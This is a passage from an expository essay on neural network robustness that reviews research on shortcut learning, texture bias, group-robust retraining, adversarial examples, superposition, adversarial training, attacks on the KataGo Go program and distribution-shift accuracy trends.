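In this setting, all three steps of the pessimistic argument hold. An observer who knows about the simple number can forecast the errors, and different networks share them. Three kinds of network trained on the artificial data were vulnerable to essentially the same small change, which was nearly all in the simple number. A classifier that averaged all $d$ features could withstand changes of size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, whereas a change of fixed size is enough to fool the trained networks. But the networks are large enough to represent the robust classifier, so the limit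 on their robustness comes from the training.

One experiment is hard to reconcile with the fragile-feature view, which holds that networks rely on fragile features because they are trained only for accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, while each slab number (now with seven slabs) still allowed 100%. The networks used the noisy number anyway and scored about 95%, and a search over training settings didn't help. Training for accuracy therefore produced a rule that was both fragile and less accurate than the alternative. Combining several networks or training them on adversarial examples helped somewhat, but the networks still didn't use the complex features.

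The bias may be weaker on other data. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape was the intended feature. It learned colour first, but shape became dominant later in training. Smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update) reduced the dependence on colour, and random noise in the pictures increased it. Shah and colleagues had also varied the batch size, but this did not reduce the bias. Perhaps a digit's shape is much easier to learn than their seven alternating slabs, which would explain the difference.

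Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, planted a cue and then tried to repair the damage. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel patch in the lower right corner of every car picture. All the labels were correct, and the training error kept falling. But after 20 passes through the patched data, accuracy on cars without the patch had dropped by about 28 percentage points.

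To measure how much the network depended on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of things other than cars. The patch changed the network's answer on 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% before the network had trained on patched cars. To repair the network, they gave it another round of training that replayed thousands of pictures and added 50 more. About half of the 50 showed patched objects that weren't cars, with their true labels, and the rest showed ordinary cars. Afterward, the patch changed about 10.1% of answers, and accuracy on ordinary cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Using the same 50 pictures without patches reduced the share of changed answers only to about 24.8%, so more than a third of the improvement came from extra training in general. With 200 added pictures, the share fell to about 5.8%, still well above the original 1.2%.

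This is good evidence for the engineering view, because a few well-chosen examples removed most of a predictable weakness. The same update did no evident harm to networks that had never trained on the patch. However, Zhang and colleagues knew exactly what to correct. They had also made the patch strong enough to change at least 30 percentage points more answers in trial runs, so the 33.5% doesn't indicate how readily networks pick up such cues in general.

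### The dispute about texture

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and a network could use either to recognize it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with an algorithm that redraws one picture in the style of another. One of the resulting pictures showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs, then the standard type of image network) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

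When people chose one of the two conflicting answers, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, did so only 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues then removed the suspected cause by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When they trained a ResNet-50 on the redrawn images, the share of its answers that matched shape rather than texture rose to 81%. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under almost every distortion they tried, although its training included none of them. In a separate test with 15 kinds of image corruption, training on original and redrawn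 photographs together cut the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3.

This looks like strong support for at least the milder form of the shallow-rule view, because the networks used a surface cue and became more robust when training removed it. The architecture stayed the same, so the texture bias came from the data and wasn't a permanent limit of CNNs. But redrawing the photographs also exposed the network to a huge variety of colours and brushstrokes, which could have improved robustness by itself. The blur results also fit the shape explanation poorly. Blurring leaves an object's overall shape largely intact, yet the network trained on paintings was *more* vulnerable to it. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

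Later work makes the link between shape and robustness look weaker. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cite two such results in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found that redrawing pictures may improve robustness independently of shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. If so, a network's preference for texture may help predict how it will label a picture of a cat with elephant skin, but may not help predict how well it will classify pictures with snow or fog.

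Burgert and colleagues also dispute the original finding, and make three objections to the test:

- The "texture" in the pictures carried colour and pieces of outline as well.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture answer.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

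A network that follows the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues might still manage well without it, so preferring a cue doesn't prove dependence on it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

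| | Coarse shuffle (global shape) | Fine shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the fine shuffle broke up local shape than when smoothing suppressed texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the parts of an object. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because by their measurements smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely and that the shuffle adds artificial block edges. Smoothing also reduced the basic network's accuracy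 by a fifth but people's by only about 2%, so texture still seems to matter more to the network than to people.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture broadly enough to include small repeated shapes, such as many bottles in one picture. Both papers find that a CNN with basic training depends on small-scale detail more than people do, and that different training reduces this dependence. The dispute matters more for repair, because an engineer who blames texture will alter different pictures from one who blames local shape.

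### Retraining with group labels

When engineers know the shortcut, they can sort the training examples by it. The photographs of cows and camels fall into four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. *Group-robust training* applies the worst-environment measure of Arjovsky and colleagues to these groups. It minimises the highest error rate among the groups rather than the average error rate.

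This rules out the background classifier, which is wrong about every cow on sand. It selects the breed-blind classifier, whose error rate in its worst groups is 10% if belted cattle make up the same share of the cows on grass and on sand. The best-known version, GroupDRO, needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to record the background of each photograph.

Other methods need fewer labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network normally, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. It uses the regularity of the errors, since a network that classifies animals by background mostly misclassifies animals in unusual places. Last-layer retraining keeps the layers that extract features and uses data with balanced groups to refit only the final layer, which turns features into an answer. Both still need group labels on a smaller held-out set.

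Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared these methods on standard tests. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. In UrbanCars, the background and a second object are both shortcuts. CelebA is a collection of portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
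|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| JTT | Held-out set | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| GroupDRO | Training set | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out set | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

These results come from a single-author preprint, and AI tools helped produce its proofs, code and text, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. But the gains are large, and they show that low accuracy on a predictable group of inputs can be improved.

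Group labels are much less useful when a group has very few examples. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. If the shortcuts are independent, all four disagree with the label in only about 6 pictures per million, so a training set of 8,000 will usually contain no such pictures. Accuracy on the worst group was 34.4% with GroupDRO, 43.6% with last-layer retraining, and about 71% with training on pictures in which all four shortcuts were randomised.

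Last-layer retraining also assumes that the earlier layers still extract the right features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, offer a way to check this. They train one network on clean data and another on data with a planted shortcut, then combine the second network's features with a classifier trained on clean data. The extra error that the shortcut causes splits into two parts:

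$$\underbrace{\text{er}(\text{shortcut}) - \text{er}(\text{combined})}_{\text{a new classifier can recover}} + \underbrace{\text{er}(\text{combined}) - \text{er}(\text{clean})}_{\text{lost from the features}}$$

Across four architectures and three datasets, they found that no single block of layers accounts for the damage. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers by losing features that would have worked on clean data. Retraining only the last layer may therefore fail to repair the network. When Alavi did this with edited pictures, accuracy on the worst group of a Waterbirds variant reached 95.7%, using a network that had already learned general features from ImageNet. The same method reached only 19.0% for cats and dogs, because that network had been trained from scratch and never learned to represent the animals properly.

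### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Alavi cites *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that suppressing one shortcut can increase a network's reliance on another. JTT has this effect in Alavi's own UrbanCars runs, closing the accuracy gap caused by the background but widening the one caused by the second object.

Alavi explains the effect with a simplified model in which a classifier combines several cues. Suppose an animal's shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time, or with odds of 9 to 1. The background does so with odds of 19 to 1, and a photo agency's watermark with odds of 4 to 1. If the cues are independent once the label is fixed, standard logistic regression with unlimited data learns to multiply the odds of the cues that favour an answer and divide by the odds of those against it. When the shape indicates the correct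 label but a shortcut indicates the wrong one, the classifier is right if the result for the correct label is above 1.

Engineers can remove a shortcut by editing the training pictures without changing their labels, for example by giving each animal a random background. The cue then no longer predicts the label, so the classifier learns to ignore it.

| Shortcut removed | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
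|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 4 ÷ 19 = 1.9, right | 9 × 19 ÷ 4 = 42.8, right | 9 ÷ (19 × 4) = 0.12, wrong |
| Watermark | 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47, wrong | 9 × 19 = 171, right | 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47, wrong |
| Background | 9 × 4 = 36, right | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, right | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, right |
| Both | 9, right | 9, right | 9, right |

Removing the watermark makes the classifier fail on cows on sand that it used to get right with the watermark's help. Shape and watermark together outweighed the background, but shape alone isn't enough. This can happen even if the network puts no more weight on the background than before.

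The table also shows that a repair needn't cover every shortcut. Removing the background is enough, because shape outweighs the watermark when the watermark is the only shortcut left. In general, the model classifies every group correctly when the odds for the intended feature exceed the product of the odds for the remaining shortcuts. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups may. An engineer who tracks a single group could therefore abandon a repair that was working, or keep one that only moved errors to other groups.

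The repair still lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The classifier in the example is right on 96.7% of them when it uses all three cues, but on 90% once it relies on shape. Tsipras and colleagues derived the same kind of trade-off for adversaries. It arises here because shape, the intended feature, does not always indicate the right class.

Real networks followed the model fairly closely. In the Waterbirds variant, the planted shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and removing the watermark shortcut reduced it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, to 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, and to 98.2% with both removed. In the experiment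 with cats and dogs, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes went in the predicted direction. The one prediction that failed was that some groups would be unaffected. Their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, apparently because the shortcuts had helped the network classify animals it couldn't otherwise recognise.

Bad edits are a further risk. An automatic editor might replace the cow with a camel but keep the label "cow", which makes shape look less reliable than it is. If a fraction $\delta$ of the edits are wrong in this way, the apparent reliability of shape falls from 0.9 to $0.9 - 0.8\delta$. This value has to stay above 0.8 if the watermark is still in place, so training can tolerate up to 12.5% bad edits. If both shortcuts are removed, it only has to stay above 0.5, and the tolerance rises to 50%. Real networks tolerated fewer bad edits. When edits covered only the background in the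 Waterbirds variant, 5% bad edits cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%, and got a closer prediction of 3% only after allowing for the unequal class sizes.

### Finding the shortcut

All these repairs start from a known shortcut. Alavi also tried to find shortcuts automatically from a network's mistakes, using other AI models to describe how the pictures it got wrong differed from those it confidently got right, and to suggest possible causes. Alavi then edited each suspected cue and measured how much the network's score changed. The procedure identified the background in Waterbirds, both shortcuts in UrbanCars, and gender in CelebA.

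This supports the engineering view, because the pattern in the errors led to the cause. Fixing the cause was harder. With ready-made edits that changed exactly what they needed to, worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, higher than with any of the methods that use group labels. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 80.0% and 72.0%, and it didn't improve at all on CelebA. Many of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had left the background essentially unchanged.

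A shortcut can also be present without producing an obvious pattern of errors. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts together, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven were enough to keep it the same. A test that looked for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the network's score found all eight. An algorithm also cannot always work out from the training data which cue is the shortcut, because, as Alavi notes, two causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

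Planted shortcuts also make the problem easier because a patch in the corner has a clear boundary, and an experimenter can remove it without touching the car. Texture and local shape are harder to separate, which is partly why the dispute over texture has lasted. Planted cues can exaggerate the problem too, since investigators often choose them to be simple, strong and almost perfectly aligned with the label. Large gains on them may not carry over to other data. When Alavi applied the same approach to judging whether one sentence follows from another, training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentence raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 64.7% on a test designed to expose shortcuts.

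## Adversarial tests, where errors are searched for

In an adversarial test, the investigator takes a network trained on ordinary data, with no planted cue, and searches for small changes to its inputs that make it fail. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which change to the picture would raise the network's error fastest, alters the picture slightly in that direction, pulls it back if it has gone past the permitted limit, and repeats this perhaps 50 or 100 times. The fast gradient sign method is roughly the same search with a single step.

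Many of these errors *transfer*, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others that have different architectures and learned from different samples of the data. An error found only after a hundred steps of searching could easily be an accident of one network's weights, and would then reveal little about the rule the network had learned. But separate accidents can't explain errors that transfer, so the cause must be something the networks have in common, such as their near-linearity, the patterns in their training data, or the way they store what they learn.

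### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has changed the picture in the most damaging permitted way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

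A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a measure of coat texture averages +0.1 for cows and −0.1 for camels, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3. The measure helps classify ordinary pictures, but the attack can change its averages to −0.2 for cows and +0.2 for camels, so that it indicates the wrong animal.

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

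1. They trained an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class at random and altered the picture very slightly until the network assigned it to that class. A picture of a dog might now get the answer "cat", although it still looked like the same dog.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, so the dog's label became "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set would look wrong.
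4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it would have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the new network scored 87.9%, and the one trained on the original data scored 96.6%.

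A second version of the experiment rules out visible information leaking into the new labels as the main explanation. Such a leak could occur if an alteration that pushes a dog towards "cat" made the picture very slightly cat-like even to a person. Instead of choosing targets at random, Ilyas and colleagues gave each class a fixed wrong target, so that every dog was relabelled "cat", for example, and every cat was relabelled as something else. A dog's visible shape then predicts the label "cat" perfectly in training, so a network that learned from visible shape would call every ordinary dog a cat and score 0% in the test. The actual scores were 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes. When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, the scores were 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

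I think it's hard to read these results as anything but evidence that at least some attacks add real patterns of the target class.

The new network learned only from changes that had fooled a different network, yet it classified ordinary pictures well. This complicates the second step of the pessimistic argument. People wouldn't accept a faint texture as the reason a picture shows a cat, so a rule based on it is a surface rule in that sense, but the rule also works on new pictures. The experiment doesn't test whether it would still work under a distribution shift, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures.

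The same idea could explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures they had made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. Five architectures are only weak evidence of a correlation, but a result by Preetum Nakkiran also fits this explanation. He designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and found that a network couldn't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them.

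### How real the fragile patterns are

The relabelling experiment shows that the patterns are useful to networks that learn from labelled pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* argues that this is too weak a test, because even a meaningless mark can predict a label if the two appear together often enough. The paper adds three ways of training without labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. It uses each method to train networks on pictures that contain mainly fragile patterns, then uses a simple linear classifier to measure how much the networks have learned about the classes.

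On CIFAR-10, the fragile patterns did badly. With the least successful of the four training methods, they gave only 31% of the accuracy that method reached on natural pictures. For patterns taken from an adversarially trained network, this figure was at least 79% with every method. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they shared an architecture.

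This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without overturning it. Networks that learn from labels still share the fragile patterns and the errors that come with them. But if the patterns help with only one training method, they look more like shortcuts, and the shared errors are better evidence about that method than about neural networks in general. This also gives the engineering view some support, since networks trained in different ways are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

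Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give a reason to think fragile patterns are less arbitrary than they look. A fragile pattern could be an artefact of the dataset, unrelated to the animal pictured, or a small piece of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To tell these apart, Springer and colleagues trained networks on fixed wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only fragile patterns could help. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt so that only *robust* patterns were informative. If the two sorts of pattern were unrelated, the networks should have scored below chance, because training had taught them to link visible shapes with the wrong classes.

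On the nine ImageNet classes they scored 22% to 24%, about twice the chance rate of 11%. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much weaker, with scores of only 11% to 14% where chance is 10%. These results suggest that at least some fragile patterns are related to the patterns people use. A network that relies on these fragile patterns has learned something about dogs, but in a form that an attacker can easily reverse.

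Other adversarial examples are accidents of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* identifies them by training four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting weights, and showing them each adversarial example. If the copies' average answer changes about as much as it would between real pictures of the two classes, the attack probably used patterns in the data. If it hardly changes, the paper calls the example an "adversarial bug".

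The mix depended on how much the attacker could change. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that moved the copies by less than a tenth of a real change of class was:

- 64.3% when the attacker could change each input by 1/255;
- 39.6% at 3/255;
- 14.5% at 5/255;
- 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10.

Calling everything that transfers a "feature" would be circular if transfer were the only evidence. The paper therefore repeated the relabelling experiment with examples designed not to transfer. Networks trained on them scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, so they learned essentially nothing about ordinary pictures. Bugs are also unstable. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or change of colour, 86% of the examples designed not to transfer were classified correctly again, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial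 examples.

The two weaknesses need different repairs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. Against attacks of size 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But attackers still needed an average change of about 3/255 to manipulate the shared patterns, whereas adversarial training raised this to about 13/255. Testing only with very weak attacks could therefore make a network seem robust when it merely has fewer bugs.

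### Features that share space

Networks may also share errors because they store information in similar ways. Many researchers who study the inside of networks assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. If the directions are at right angles, the next layer can read one feature without interference from the others. But a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, and a network may need many more features than that. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

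Write $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ for how strongly the feature is present. If $h$ is the layer's activity, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

A network's reading of one feature includes interference from other features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the direction for "camel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. In an ordinary picture, perhaps three of the 50 are fully present, which adds 0.3 to the camel reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real camel would. The small changes add up as they do in the linear account, but here the overlaps determine which changes work.

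Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes networks more vulnerable to attack. They used small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more of the features when each one appears less often, which increases superposition. Attacks did more damage as superposition rose, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

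Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from real networks, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. They fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The descriptions were more accurate for the more robust versions, as would be expected if those versions had less superposition. However, a smaller or simpler set of features might produce the same result, even if the directions overlapped just as much. In the last stage of the network, attacks also activated about 351 features, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures.

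In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the correct answer can always be computed. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because they can compute the correct answer for any input, they can check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

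When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the overlaps predicted what they would look like. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the best attack should be proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ contains the weights leading into the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions it uses to read out the two classes. The attacks that PGD found pointed almost exactly this way, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0.

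The same model explains when networks share errors. Features that often occur together would interfere most, so training tends to arrange them to minimize that interference. When the inputs had no such correlations, each network could arrange its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features came in correlated pairs, which fixes part of the arrangement, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, networks with different starting weights ended up with nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. These rates come from the artificial task, not from photographs.

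This is a clear counterexample to the idea that patterned errors show a network has learned surface rules. The networks had learned roughly the right rule, to add up the evidence and choose the largest total, and they got more than 95% of ordinary inputs right. Yet their errors under attack were predictable from the weights, and when the data were correlated, the networks shared almost all of these errors. The limit came from the width of one layer and disappeared when that layer was wide enough.

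It is less clear how much of the vulnerability of real image networks comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the answer. When that layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps implied. But that network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, also raised the correlation without deliberate narrowing, because the network effectively used fewer dimensions. Superposition is therefore enough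 to cause vulnerability, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. It may matter more in earlier layers, which are harder to examine.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with fragile features. He used the same small networks as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features 30 times larger than the other 70, which were the weak ones. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he reported. With ordinary training, it kept all of them at two of the four settings. On this account, adversarial training removes the features an attacker can easily reverse, which leaves more room for the rest.

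The result is neat, but the experiment's design largely guarantees it. An attacker could move each input by 10% of its average size, which is about 1 under the paper's settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Keeping the weak features would therefore do little to help a network trained against this attack. Elimadi also left out settings where both kinds of training dropped most features or kept them all. The experiment supports the explanation as a possibility, and showing more would require testing it on real networks.

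Superposition and fragile features can both be part of the cause. A pattern in the data may be useful but fragile because of how the network stores it, in which case storing it differently could make it robust. Gorton and Lewis are more pessimistic about how robust networks can become. They argue that if superposition is the main cause, robustness involves an unavoidable tradeoff, because a network without superposition can represent fewer features. But this tradeoff applies to a network of a given size, so it isn't a reason to think that a larger network couldn't be robust.

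### How far adversarial training has got

The most successful general defence is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to minimise a smooth version of $R^{\text{adv}}$, the error rate under attack, instead of the ordinary error. An attack such as PGD alters each picture in a batch to make the current network fail, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives each altered picture its original, correct label. The attack on the next batch targets the adjusted network. With ten attack steps per batch, this takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

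*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports results for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to each input | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Both columns use the same architecture, so the ordinary network's near-total failure isn't a limit of that architecture. But the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points, in line with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data, and most of the gain is gone at 16/255. This loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one, and only robust training produces the robust one.

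A weak attack makes any defence look good, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of several strong attacks. A network from 2019, trained with extra unlabelled pictures, scores 59.53% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reported about 74% in 2024, roughly three points above the previous record. The best networks score close to 100% on the same pictures when they are unaltered, so a large gap remained after five years.

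Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how much of the gap larger networks and more data could close. They fitted formulas to the results of many training runs to predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas predict slow improvement that levels off at about 90%. The team concluded that scaling up existing methods was impractical for getting far beyond 74%.

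They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. On small pictures, 8/255 is apparently enough for an attack on a robust network to change what a person sees. Such changes don't count against robustness, so the last ten points or so come from a fault in the test, not a limit on networks. The human study was small, and the 90% for networks is extrapolated well beyond any network they trained, so the match between the two figures may be partly luck.

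The remaining 16 points or so are a real shortfall, which bears on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Larger networks and more data do help, as Christiano expected. But the predicted gains are so slow that the computing needed with 2024 methods looks unrealistic, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. A better training method could change the forecast, because the formulas apply only to methods like those used in the runs they were fitted to.

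### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Small pictures are an awkward test because researchers have to decide which changes are too small to matter. The board game Go avoids this difficulty because the rules determine who has won and an opponent may make any legal move. The best Go programs also play far better than any person, so a lack of general ability can't explain their mistakes.

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well. Its best-known method is to lead KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo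 responds too late and loses the whole group.

These errors are predictable. KataGo makes them repeatedly, anyone who knows the attack can anticipate them, and other superhuman Go programs make them too, even though the attacker never trained against those programs. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat the programs without a computer's help.

This is better evidence for the shallow-rule view than most adversarial pictures are. The same rules determine whether a group of stones is in danger whatever its shape, so a network that had learned a fully general way to judge danger would not misjudge rings in particular. KataGo's network seems to use a method that works for common shapes but fails for an unusual one. The games alone can't show what that method is, but they do show that a network can be extremely strong on average and still make a simple, systematic mistake, and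 that searching ahead didn't reliably correct it.

The mistake also looks like an ideal case for the engineering view, because the developers knew exactly what to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness. The second repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained the program against them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the weakness.

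Some of the defences protected against attacks that researchers already knew, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trick but not the general case. Changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness, so it isn't due only to convolutional networks. Researchers could describe the failure in a sentence and produce as many examples of it as they liked, but they couldn't repair it with these defences. Three failed defences don't prove that no defence can work, and training against a much wider variety of attackers might do better.

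## Distribution-shift tests, where data come from new sources

Most networks never face opponents that search for their weak spots, like those that beat KataGo, but nearly all eventually receive data from a new source, such as another camera, another hospital or a later year. Researchers measure the effect of a new source by testing a network twice, once on unseen examples from its training source (familiar data) and once on examples from another source (new data).

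### The accuracy line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran distribution-shift tests on more than 3,000 models. When they plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a later dataset whose makers closely copied the original procedure, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. The figure was 99.6% among 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a similar copy, ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite pictures from later years.

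The line is straight only after a change of scale. The *probit* function, written $\Phi^{-1}$, turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted $a = 0.946$ and $b = -0.309$ for ImageNetV2. A network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should then score about 63% on ImageNetV2, and one with 85% should score about 75%.

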